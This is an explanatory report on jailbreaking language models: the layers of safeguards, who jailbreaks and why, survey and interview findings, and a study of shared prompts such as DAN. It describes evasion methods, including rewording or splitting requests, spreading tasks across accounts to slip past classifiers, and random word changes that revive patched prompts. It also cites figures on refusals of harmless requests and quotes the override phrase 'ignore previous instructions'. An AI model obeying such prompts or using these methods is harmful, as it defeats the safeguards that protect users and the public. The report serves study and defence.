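# Who jailbreaks language models, why, and what that implies for safeguards

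## What jailbreaking is and why motives matter

Jailbreaking a language model means using it in a way that gets past the safeguards its maker has put in place to stop people using it for harm. A language model is the AI system behind a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. It responds to typed requests, known as prompts, by writing text and, increasingly, by carrying out tasks on a computer. Many jailbreaks consist only of one or more unusually worded prompts.

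Companies define jailbreaking slightly differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reserves the term for prompts that overcome a model's training to refuse. Anthropic applies it to unusual prompting that bypasses any of a model's safeguards. Anthropic's broader definition is more useful because commercial chatbots now rely on several safeguards at once.

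The word "jailbreaking" came to chatbots from phones. It may have started with tools for breaking out of a "jail", a walled-off part of a Unix system, but iPhone owners made it popular as a name for removing Apple's restrictions. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, an interview study of people who attack language models, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) report that some early iPhone users did this to change the background image or install pirated software. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people posted many screenshots of rule-breaking answers on Twitter and Reddit and called these jailbreaks too. Jailbreaking a phone took specialist knowledge, but anyone who can write a sentence can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and Inie and colleagues connect the activity's sudden popularity with that low barrier.

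### The layers of safeguards

A hosted chatbot runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can intervene before, during and after a conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the security term "defense in depth" for combining these interventions, since no single mechanism is reliable but someone who wants to misuse the model has to get past all of them.

The first layer of safeguards is training. After initial training on a large body of text, a model has broad abilities but no safety rules. Its maker then trains it further, using examples of good refusals and ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems, until it declines certain kinds of request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says the weakness of this method is that it changes the model's surface behaviour without removing the underlying ability. A jailbreak at this layer is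 a way of asking that the trained refusals do not cover. A forbidden request may succeed if the user rewords it, breaks it into steps or sets it in another context.

Developers respond by training their models against such attacks, and this can help a good deal. When OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of hostile prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. The comparison favors the newer model because automated attackers had written the prompts specifically to break earlier ones. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra was not simply reproducing refusals it had learned in training. OpenAI ran the test on the model alone, with all other safeguards switched off.

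The next layer is safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the ones they rate as dangerous. OpenAI runs two stages. A fast classifier flags anything related to biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks, and a slower model then sorts the flagged material by type of threat and blocks anything in the high-risk categories. Some of the classifiers read the main model's internal activity instead of its text, and can pause an answer halfway through while a second check runs. A jailbreak must therefore get the model to answer and also keep the request and the answer from looking dangerous to the classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some classifiers miss a harmful task when a user spreads it over several innocent-looking requests or several accounts.

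Anthropic compensates for such misses by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. As a result, users sometimes have reasonable requests refused, which is known as a false positive. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it softened this effect by passing flagged requests to an older, less capable model and telling the user so. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

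Access rules determine which version of a model a person can use. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for verified defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code demonstrating that a software flaw is open to attack) under the standard safeguards, and 92% under the settings for verified defenders. A person can get past access rules by misusing an identity, for example through a false application or somebody else's account, but not with a clever prompt. OpenAI lists compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for.

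A jailbreak that gets past these safeguards still leaves a record. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises conversations and searches the summaries for patterns that no single message would reveal. Company staff also watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to spot new jailbreaks. This monitoring comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can shorten the time the technique keeps working. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot rule out even universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of blocked behaviour, and says it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

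The last layer acts on the account. OpenAI may watch a suspicious user more closely, switch the account to a stricter setting, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build on its models can label requests by end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the app's other users. A banned user can try to open another account, so Anthropic has defences against fraudulent sign-ups. Presumably a ban hurts a hobbyist with one personal account more than a criminal who has a supply of them.

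### Prompt injection and open-weight models

Prompt injection resembles jailbreaking but involves different people. Somebody plants instructions in material that another person's AI system will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may obey because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's document.

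The candidate in that example never touches the recruiter's system, whereas a jailbreaker is the user and wants an answer that the maker withholds. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as the blogger Willison (2024) complained, and companies have added to the confusion. IBM's *AI jailbreak* lists prompt injection as a jailbreaking technique, while OpenAI speaks of "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the instructions of the developer who set up the system. The distinction matters for a study of motives because jailbreakers can often say they want to use their own tools freely, which someone who tampers with a stranger's software can hardly claim.

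The other activity related to jailbreaking is altering an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The user does not need a clever prompt, because further training on harmful examples can remove the model's refusals. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen examples are sometimes enough. A model on a private computer also has no classifier unless the owner installs one, and no company can monitor the conversation or ban the account. Open-weight models matter here mainly because a person whom a hosted chatbot refuses can switch to a less restricted model instead of jailbreaking the chatbot. The word "circumvention" covers both.

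### Why motive matters

Jailbreaks differ depending on who finds them, so it matters who jailbreaks language models, what they want, and whether their opinion of the rules affects how long safeguards hold.

Suppose a hobbyist, a tester and a criminal each discover the same hole in a model's safeguards. The hobbyist posts it online, where anyone can use it and the developer can read about it. This happened constantly in the early months of ChatGPT, when, as Inie and colleagues recount, a few prolific posters kept public collections that served both other jailbreakers and the developers who urgently needed to close the gaps. If the tester reports the hole privately, the safeguard is just as weak until it is fixed, but hardly anyone knows, and the developer can fix it before the knowledge spreads. The criminal tells no one, so the developer doesn't know there is anything to fix, and the hole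 stays open until monitoring catches the abuse or someone else finds the same trick.

Anthropic accounts for part of this difference in a draft scale for grading the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale scores four factors, including how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. On that factor, a public technique gets the highest score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The scale is less useful for a jailbreak that a criminal finds and keeps secret, because graders can't assess a technique they haven't seen.

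The tester is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. Developers now invite much of this testing. OpenAI had four private organisations attack Astra and told them at which stage its safeguards had blocked them; none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The company's own automated search, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that yielded help with writing exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Inie and colleagues extend the term to uninvited amateurs, provided they share their results for the benefit of model developers and the public. People can use exactly the same prompt to test a model professionally, to entertain themselves or to help commit a crime.

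What happens to a safeguard depends on what people do with the jailbreaks they find. Motive helps predict what they will do and what might change it, but it doesn't determine the outcome. A hobbyist who wishes nobody harm can still help a criminal by posting a working technique. Money or public credit could plausibly persuade a hobbyist to report a flaw instead of posting it, but neither seems likely to persuade someone who already earns more from keeping it unfixed.

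The question of what people think of the rules arises because safeguards also stop users who mean no harm. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured this for OpenAI. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. People whose harmless requests are refused have a reason unrelated to weapons to look for a way around the safeguards.

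Whether users try to get around a rule may depend on legitimacy, meaning their belief that the company is entitled to set the rule and that the rule deserves to be followed. Refusals could also provoke jailbreak attempts if they trigger what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. A stricter safeguard would then lead more people to search for holes in it, and some of them would publish what they found. But nearly everyone who meets a refusal may just do something else. In that case, companies could block as broadly as their customers will tolerate, which would make the chatbots less useful but wouldn't make the safeguards fail sooner.

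### The evidence and the people it misses

Researchers have studied these questions by interviewing jailbreakers, collecting the prompts they post, and reading logs of real conversations. Companies and investigators have published reports on criminal cases. Experiments, most of them older than chatbots, test how people respond to prohibitions. Jailbreaking can also be compared with the longer history of people modifying phones and game consoles, and with the right-to-repair movement, which holds that owners may fix and alter what they have bought. These sources have different gaps. For example, interviewees give only the reasons they are willing to share, and logs show what people typed but seldom why they typed it.

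Most of this material is biased toward people who publish or volunteer, because they are much easier to study than people who hide. Recruitment for the study by Inie and colleagues shows how this happens. In December 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed 28 people, starting with the most active participants in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking and asking each one to suggest others. This was a sensible way to find experts in such a new field. The resulting group included employees of Microsoft and Google, several academics and one person who managed inventory at a weed farm. Most were men; the researchers approached twelve people who were not male, and four agreed to talk.

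The researchers concluded from these interviews that the activity is non-malicious. That may well be true of the community they studied. But someone who sells access to a jailbroken chatbot has good reason to avoid a recorded video call with academics, so we can't infer from the interviews what share of all jailbreakers are criminals.

Reports of criminal cases are biased the other way, since they contain only people whose conduct was serious or careless enough to attract an investigation. Neither interviews nor case reports are good at finding the user who copies a prompt from a forum, tries it once and forgets about it. Such users don't attract interviewers' attention or do enough harm to interest investigators, so if they appear anywhere, it is probably in chat logs.

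## What jailbreakers say in interviews

The study by Inie and colleagues is the main source on how jailbreakers describe themselves. The researchers interviewed 28 people within about two months of ChatGPT's release, before the activity had a settled name, and they began without a definition of it. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build an explanation from what participants say instead of testing an existing one. The method suits a new activity but isn't meant for counting, so the researchers mostly avoid figures. They use "most" for more than 14 participants, "many" and "several" for seven to 13, "some" for four to six, and "few" for two or three.

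### The participants and the method

Each interviewee suggested others, a method known as snowball sampling. It works well when a group is small and its members know each other, which seems to have been true here. One participant said the active core was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter". Participants' job titles included machine learning engineer, penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems to test them), startup founder, artist and game designer. Eight participants had doctorates, and two gave high school as their highest education. Some worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time.

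Twenty-four of the 28 people interviewed were men. The researchers suggest that women may be less drawn to tinkering with technology, as earlier studies found, but they leave this for others to test. Since most of the non-male practitioners they approached declined, the sample may also exaggerate the imbalance.

The interviews took place by video call and lasted just under an hour on average. After the first one, the researchers asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples made the conversation much more productive. They then labelled passages in the transcripts by topic. Two researchers labelled three interviews together, then invited one of the three interviewees to join the analysis because they valued his knowledge of social questions. He was evidently Jonathan Stray, the paper's second author, whom the acknowledgments also list as a participant.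 The three of them labelled 12 more interviews, and Inie labelled the last 13 alone. In total, they applied 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages. They grouped the labels into 16 categories and arranged the categories around a central one as its causes, context, strategies and consequences.

Bringing in Stray, a participant, helped because Stray could recognise what other jailbreakers meant. It also meant that a jailbreaker helped decide how to describe the group.

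### Five defining traits

Participants didn't agree on what to call the activity. Six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming, four said prompt injection and only two said jailbreaking. Others offered scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. The researchers chose large language model (LLM) red teaming, which they defined as a manual, non-malicious team effort that seeks limits and requires an "alchemist mindset".

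Red teamers look for a model's limits, which separates red teaming from ordinary use. They also asked chatbots for help with an unfamiliar subject or for a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, but the researchers generally excluded such uses. One participant defined red teaming as getting a model to do something "that its creators did not want". Participants' most common metaphor for the model was a fortress, with walls to get around and a guard to bypass.

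The researchers use "manual" to mean that people write the prompts themselves instead of having software generate them. They chose this focus partly because automated attacks already existed and didn't interest them. They were interested in people's new ability to hack a computer system in plain language and judge the result by reading it. One participant challenged friends and family to try.

The "team effort" was mostly informal. People picked up each other's ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, altered them and posted the results. One participant compared this to improvised comedy. Participants were careful to credit others. A blogger who had published a widely read collection of jailbreaks insisted that most of the examples came from other people. Even professional red teamers relied on Twitter for their tools, although they also had an invitation-only Slack group.

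People with the alchemist mindset accept that nobody quite knows why a given prompt works. One participant said the work felt like "hacking at something with a machete". Another liked to jokingly call prompts spells and models demons, to remind people that "you're just messing around with things you don't understand".

### Curiosity, fun and concern

Inie and colleagues divide motives into intrinsic ones, where people enjoy or care about the activity itself, and extrinsic ones, where they do it for a reward. Most participants were mainly intrinsically motivated, by curiosity, fun or concern about harm.

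Participants often started out curious about whether a model would do some particular thing. One described falling into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" and spending an hour or two on something they hadn't meant to try. Others had larger questions, such as how the technology would affect their own lives. Some were artists who treated the models as a new medium.

Most participants did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Failure could be fun too. Someone who tried to get a fight scene between two fictional characters got a story in which they sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged, and thought it was funnier than the fight would have been. Some participants made a game of getting the model to produce a fixed target, such as a drug recipe, ideas for crimes, or instructions for raising the dead or turning the world into paper clips. Players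 who asked how to raise the dead plainly wanted to beat the refusal and had no use for the answer. The same is probably true of many who asked for the drug recipe, but a company that sees only the request can't tell.

Many participants mentioned concern about harm, the most serious motive. One didn't want Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or anyone else to believe that the company had its models under control, and wanted people to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Others hoped to establish good practice in a field that had none, or to warn software developers against building products that a hostile prompt could wreck.

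The jailbreakers interviewed often disagreed with the companies about what counted as harm. Several questioned whether offensive language, which got most of the press attention, was the real danger. One thought preventing it was commercially important, for example in customer service, but doubted that it mattered much in theory. Another distinguished between a private chatbot that is rude to the person who provoked it, which bothers nobody else, and a social media bot that someone tricks into insulting strangers. They worried more about misinformation and automated hacking than about offensive language. It seems these participants would have accepted some rules as legitimate, but not the ones they most often saw chatbots enforce.

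The extrinsic motives were work and recognition. Some participants already did this professionally. One who didn't said "I want somebody to hire me to do this", and another, who worked on language technology, felt a need to understand the new models quickly to stay employable. Many mentioned credit from other people online, which gives them a reason to publish their results that someone who only wants an answer doesn't have. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the Canterbury Tales, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

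The published account of motives has no category for people who needed an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. The researchers used labels such as "getting around block", "censorship" and "unwanted safety" when coding the interviews, so the subject seems to have come up. But the paper includes no novelist or nurse who ran into a refusal during a task. This may be because experts in jailbreaking seek out refusals rather than meeting them by accident, as other people do.

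### Is the activity non-malicious?

The finding that the activity is non-malicious rests on participants' own statements that they didn't want to do harm or break the law. The researchers concede that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview, but they defend the finding by saying that they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks, and that a practice people kept secret wouldn't fit their definition of red teaming. They write that malicious people can jailbreak too, but that "red teaming is inherently non-malicious".

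This defence makes the claim true by definition, so no interview could have counted against it. If a fraudster had accepted an interview and admitted to using jailbroken chatbots to write scam messages, the researchers would have had to class the fraudster as something other than a red teamer. Inie and colleagues did arrive at the definition only after analysing the interviews, but by then they had already recruited from among people who jailbroke models in public.

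The acknowledgments name 26 of the 28 participants, and the other two preferred to stay anonymous. Participants cared how they came across. One spoke of subjugating AI agents and later asked, apparently half joking, not to have their name on "that data point". The researchers removed even the participant number from the quotation.

The interviews give good reason to believe that the people interviewed meant no harm. They published their methods, credited each other and in some cases warned developers, which fits what they said. They were also aware of the risks, and between them listed phone scams, spam, bullying and automated hacking among the things people could do with a language model. Only one recalled any negative feedback for posting jailbreaks, from someone who complained that the publicity was turning jailbreaking into "a new passion".

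### Pliny the Liberator

Most later interviews are with individuals. The pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, earlier known as Pliny the Prompter, has explained their views at the greatest length. In May 2024, Pliny posted a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after the company unveiled the model. VentureBeat (2024) then interviewed Pliny by direct message and printed the exchange. Pliny had never jailbroken anything before language models and had been jailbreaking them for about nine months.

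Asked why, Pliny answered, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Pliny said that being told no lit "a fire in my belly" and that each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over the researchers and their resources. This is close to a textbook description of reactance. However, Pliny looks for prohibitions and enjoys the contest, so we can't tell from this answer whether a refusal has the same effect on an ordinary user who didn't expect one.

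Pliny's other reason was what they call liberation, for both people and AI systems. For people, it means access to information and abilities that safeguards block, including humour, songs and medical or financial analysis. For AI systems, it means removing their "chains", which Pliny hoped would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. The second idea depends on large assumptions about what AI systems are or will become. But it means that some jailbreakers may see safeguards as wronging the model as well as the user, a complaint that more accurate refusals would not resolve.

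Pliny described the political side of jailbreaking on a technology podcast in December 2025. According to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), which is software-generated and may contain errors, Pliny said that "information wants to be free", with perhaps a few exceptions, and objected to companies acting as judges of "morality itself". Pliny also publishes system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. The argument for this is that a billion people now rely on chatbots to help them think and deserve something like the ingredient list on food. A person can accept that argument and still oppose publishing jailbreaks, since people can know a model's instructions without making the model disobey them.

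Pliny distrusts safeguards partly because they fail. Asked whether any AI system had resisted, Pliny said "Not yet" and added that each had been jailbroken on its first day. A professional red teamer whom Inie and colleagues interviewed almost three years earlier couldn't remember a failed attempt either. But Pliny's favourite test is to ask for a methamphetamine recipe, because the answer is easy to check. The maker of a model that gives one may still guard other subjects, such as biological weapons, much more heavily. OpenAI's invited testers, for instance, found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that the company rated as serious.

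Another reason, Pliny said, is that if a company blocked most jailbreaks, a malicious user would switch to an open-weight model and retrain it for the task. Pliny granted that this might not hold if the leading companies were far ahead of the open models. The argument therefore depends on the size of that gap and on what the criminal needs. Someone writing scam emails probably doesn't need the best model available, but someone looking for flaws in well-defended software might.

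Pliny also thinks that safeguards damage the models and get in the way of people with good intentions. On the podcast, Pliny gave the example of a scientist, a chemistry professor as far as Pliny remembered, who could no longer use Claude for the nonprofit he ran because Anthropic's classifier kept blocking harmless work. Pliny reported jailbreaking the model and getting the information for him. This is one anecdote from an interested party. If it is accurate, false positives led a legitimate user to ask a jailbreaker for help. One skilled jailbreaker can get around a safeguard for many people who could not do it themselves.

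For Pliny, safety means exploring what models can do as fast as possible, including the "dark corners", and then reducing harm in the physical world, as governments do by restricting sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine. Pliny calls this "danger research". Physical controls clearly help, but they work alongside other barriers, and having one barrier is not usually a reason to remove another. Some harms, such as computer viruses, also involve no physical ingredient to restrict.

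### The BASI community

Pliny founded a Discord server called BASI, which VentureBeat dates to May 2023. That date seems to conflict with Pliny's statement a year later that they had been jailbreaking for only nine months. The server began with a handful of friends from Twitter who set each other challenges. Pliny said its goals were to raise awareness, teach people to write prompts and jailbreaks, and advance red teaming, and that the ultimate hope was to bring about a benevolent superintelligence.

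The Discord server has grown a great deal since. The notes to *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast with Pliny and a colleague known as John V, give its membership as 40,000. In December 2025, the host on TWiT read out a figure of more than 100,000, with about 50,000 online at the time. Joining a Discord server takes a few seconds, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many people jailbreak models, but they suggest that the small circle of early 2023 had gained a large audience.

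Pliny and John V also lead a smaller group, BT6, which has 28 members and checks recruits for skill and integrity. The podcast's hosts sum up its attitude as "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested". Pliny chose not to compete for a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic, and one complaint was that the company would not publish the challenge data. But Pliny does take paid work, including from AI companies, and has reported flaws privately. So companies can pay a jailbreaker with strong principles to cooperate, but perhaps not on terms that require secrecy.

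Inie and colleagues saw open sharing shorten the life of jailbreaks, with methods ceasing to work from week to week during their study. But in the podcast interview, Pliny was surprised that many techniques still worked a year after publication with a few words changed, sometimes on models from other companies. Some companies had trained their models on Pliny's prompts, which made it harder to succeed with a single message, though Pliny said that a few more steps were usually enough. Both accounts could be right if developers tend to block the exact wording and leave the underlying weakness. However, Pliny has a reputation to maintain, and the interviewers didn't test the claim.

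### Absorption and its cost

Several accounts describe jailbreaking as hard to stop. SecurityWeek interviewed a former penetration tester who spent a month "laser focused" on a jailbreaking competition, won every level, and later completed all 39 challenges in another. He became a professional AI red teamer in June 2025. The magazine traces his interest to his childhood, when he altered the settings files of video games for fun to see what would happen. Some of the interviewees in early 2023 were hoping to turn a hobby into a paid job in a similar way.

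The work can also be upsetting. When the podcast hosts asked Pliny whether conversations with AI systems were ever frightening, Pliny said "Absolutely" and described testing a voice model whose output became hostile. The model kept repeating, in a strange intonation, that it was trapped and wanted Pliny to feel its pain. Pliny said that some of these episodes "stick with you", and connected them with "AI psychosis", a loose term for losing touch with reality through conversations with a chatbot. Skilled jailbreakers deliberately push models away from their usual polite manner, so they probably see this kind of output more often than other users do. Nobody seems to have measured how many jailbreakers are affected.

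### Exposing bots and learning how models work

Some writers have proposed motives that Inie and colleagues mention only briefly or not at all. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, describe people who use jailbreaks to expose automated accounts on social media. When a user suspects that a language model is writing an account's political posts, they reply by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and do something absurd. If the account stops arguing about the war in Ukraine and posts a cupcake recipe, everyone reading can see that it is a bot. The researchers regard this as a form of peace building because it breaks the illusion that large numbers of people hold a hostile opinion, without removing anyone's posts. If the suspicion is wrong, a real person receives a silly message but is not harmed.

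Day and colleagues propose this without having collected data from users, and their main illustration is a widely shared screenshot that they label as unverified. They also point out that a better-defended bot would ignore the request, which might lead readers to trust the bot more. They call the practice jailbreaking, but it is closer to prompt injection, because the user is interfering with somebody else's system and trying to override the propagandist's instructions rather than the safeguards of the company that made the model. It would be odd to count such a user as someone who rejects AI companies' rules.

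ONeill (2025), in *F\*ck Around and Find Out*, suggests that attacking a chatbot could teach beginners how it works. She draws on one observation, of a student who deliberately sabotaged the training of a machine-learning robot to understand the logic behind it. She outlines a workshop in which non-experts would jailbreak several chatbots while researchers observe what they learn. The workshop was still being designed, and the student's case did not involve jailbreaking, so it is not yet known whether the method teaches people anything.

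There is better evidence that people jailbreak to learn, whether or not they succeed. Curiosity came up throughout the interviews in early 2023. The winner of a contest at DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, writes in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* of going there to learn as much as possible about red teaming AI.

### Sex, companionship and censored topics

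No interview or survey study from 2025 or 2026 appears to focus on people who jailbreak chatbots for sexual role-play, for companionship or to discuss politically censored subjects. There seems to be no other research on the political group either. For sex and companionship, researchers have analysed online posts, and their findings suggest a motive that is almost entirely absent from the interviews with experts.

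*Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that users were often angry when they thought a company had tightened its filters. One user complained that sex with a chatbot character had been possible a month earlier, but now "I could not even kiss her neck". Others said an update had damaged a relationship. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) includes similar complaints about the role-play service Character.AI, where one user reported that the filter had begun to block cuddling. Some users of the service had little trouble getting explicit scenes and posted screenshots.

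Unlike the participants in the study by Inie and colleagues, these people want the content itself, and getting past the filter doesn't satisfy them if the scene is spoiled. Many can also switch to a service with looser rules, which is easier than jailbreaking. Posts in *Technically Love* commonly ask for or recommend such services, and a user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found Character.AI's filter frustrating and "looked for chatbots with no filters". When a user switches, the company loses a customer, but its safeguard remains intact. Posts like these can't show how often users leave, jailbreak or give up, because people who accept a filter have little reason to write about it.

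### How common the motives are

Interviews can show the range of motives, because one credible interviewee is enough to establish that someone jailbreaks for fun, for credit or out of worry about AI. But if researchers find their participants by following the most active posters, more interviews won't show how common each motive is. Measuring that requires a sample of the general population.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed chatbot users in Britain. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and questioned those who used a chatbot at least once a week. Removing careless answers left 906 people. They avoided the word "jailbreak" because people might do it without knowing the term. Instead, they asked whether a chatbot had ever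 refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to get it to do the task anyway.

About 28% of respondents had tried to get past a refusal at least once. Among the 351 who had met a refusal, 231, or roughly two-thirds, had tried. The question was very broad, so this is weaker evidence that refusals provoke circumvention than it appears. Someone who reworded a request because the chatbot had misunderstood it would count, and one respondent gave more or less that explanation. The survey also didn't cover whether the attempts worked. A safer conclusion is that trying again after a refusal is ordinary behaviour, and that an unknown share of it is jailbreaking in the sense companies use.

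The survey respondents who had tried jailbreaking were less uniform than the experts. Women made up 26% of those who tried, compared with 42% of all the chatbot users surveyed, a smaller gender gap than the interviews suggest. Respondents who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots tried more often. But when Grosse and Ebert put age, gender, technical confidence and similar traits into one statistical model, none of these traits predicted who would try.

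Respondents, who could give more than one reason, cited entertainment 121 times, exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits 129 times, and looking for specific information 120 times. The first two match the fun and curiosity that experts describe. The published account of the expert interviews doesn't mention the third, which was about as common as the others among ordinary users. A company that relied on a study of enthusiasts alone would think of jailbreaking mainly as a game or a form of protest, and would miss that many of its customers do it to get specific information.

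The survey can't show how many people have harmful aims. It offered respondents only those three reasons and a space to add their own. Two people used the space: one was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other was the one who felt misunderstood. The survey also didn't record what anyone had asked for, so a patient looking for medical information and a fraudster looking for a script could both have chosen "specific information".

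## What prompt collections, forums and chat logs show

Forum posts, prompt libraries and chat logs show which jailbreak prompts people wrote, how widely those prompts spread and how well they worked, whereas interviews and surveys record what people say about jailbreaking.

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly because users had tagged them that way. Three people who independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks. The models are long obsolete, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest, but the study followed shared jailbreaks closely for a year.

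### Who posts jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues traced the jailbreaks to 803 accounts, of which 632 (79%) posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They posted nine each on average, or about 250 in total, less than a fifth of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

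Jailbreaks were therefore posted by a wider group than the small circle described in the interviews from early 2023. Both descriptions could be right if a few people invented techniques and hundreds of others altered and reposted them. The researchers counted everyone who posted a jailbreak, original or not, and one person may have had accounts on several platforms.

Readers far outnumbered posters. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when the researchers collected their data, but the 225 jailbreaks they extracted from it came from only 183 accounts. A collection like this does not include people who copy a prompt without posting anything.

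### How a jailbreak spreads

Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreak prompts by wording to see how they changed as people passed them on. They compared every pair using edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They converted this into a similarity score and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. An algorithm then found 131 clusters of prompts with many links to each other and few to the rest. The researchers call these clusters "communities", but the people who posted the prompts in a cluster may never have had any contact.

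About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average each of these clusters came from two accounts on two sources over 42 days. For each of the 11 largest clusters, an average of 24 accounts posted versions on seven sources over 208 days.

The researchers suggest that effectiveness explains the difference, since people copy and alter prompts that work and soon forget the rest. Their own tests only weakly support this. Prompts from the large clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the smaller clusters. Being early, easy to use or entertaining may have mattered as much.

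The most widespread cluster grew from DAN, short for "do anything now", a prompt that asks the chatbot to play a character without rules. It first appeared in the data on 8 January 2023, on a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. About a month later, variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord. Jailbreaks usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord.

As people reworked the idea, they combined the character with other kinds of deception, such as pretending to have special access to the model. Prompts in the cluster that did this were more than twice as long as those in the DAN cluster. Jailbreaks in general got longer over the year, with length peaking in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. People seem to have responded to tighter safeguards by writing longer prompts, although longer prompts were not reliably more successful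 in the tests.

Some people tried to stop a jailbreak from spreading. One cluster of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord discussions, the researchers found posters asking others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Unlike the experts who published for credit, these users seem to have cared more about keeping a working tool.

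Jailbreak sharing also moved from Discord and Reddit to websites. Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit together supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to users who packaged a jailbreak with a model, offered it on a website as a ready-made service, and used forums more for promotion.

This largely reflected the growth of one site, FlowGPT. The study's other two websites supplied no prompts dated after June 2023. The figures also count prompts, so they can't show whether Discord and Reddit users moved to FlowGPT or different people started posting there.

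### Patching and rewording

Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and combined them with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They asked each question five times and counted a success only if the model gave a usable answer.

The March 2023 version answered 41% of the questions when the researchers asked directly, and 68.5% with a jailbreak. The 41% figure is high because the policy prohibited some things that the model did readily, such as giving legal opinions or helping with political campaigns. For questions about illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the success rate from 5% to 52%. The most effective prompt in the set worked almost every time.

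The June version resisted hardly any better, with a jailbreak success rate of 67.1%. In the November version, the rate fell to 10.3%. The researchers then added harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, to some of the prompts that had stopped working, and the model still refused. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak regardless of the question.

That safeguard was easy to get around. On the November version, the most successful jailbreak worked 47.7% of the time. After the researchers made small random changes to a tenth of the words, the highest success rate rose to 85.7%. They typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's earlier success rate. This supports Pliny's claim that small rewordings revive old techniques, at least for one model in late 2023. Newer safeguards that monitor the model's internal activity may be harder to get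 around this way, because they depend less on the exact wording.

The November version was also slightly worse at resisting the less popular prompts. Jailbreaks from the small clusters still succeeded 16.2% of the time, and three of them, two from Discord, worked in more than 80% of tests. Three prompts are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense if OpenAI concentrated on the jailbreaks it saw most often.

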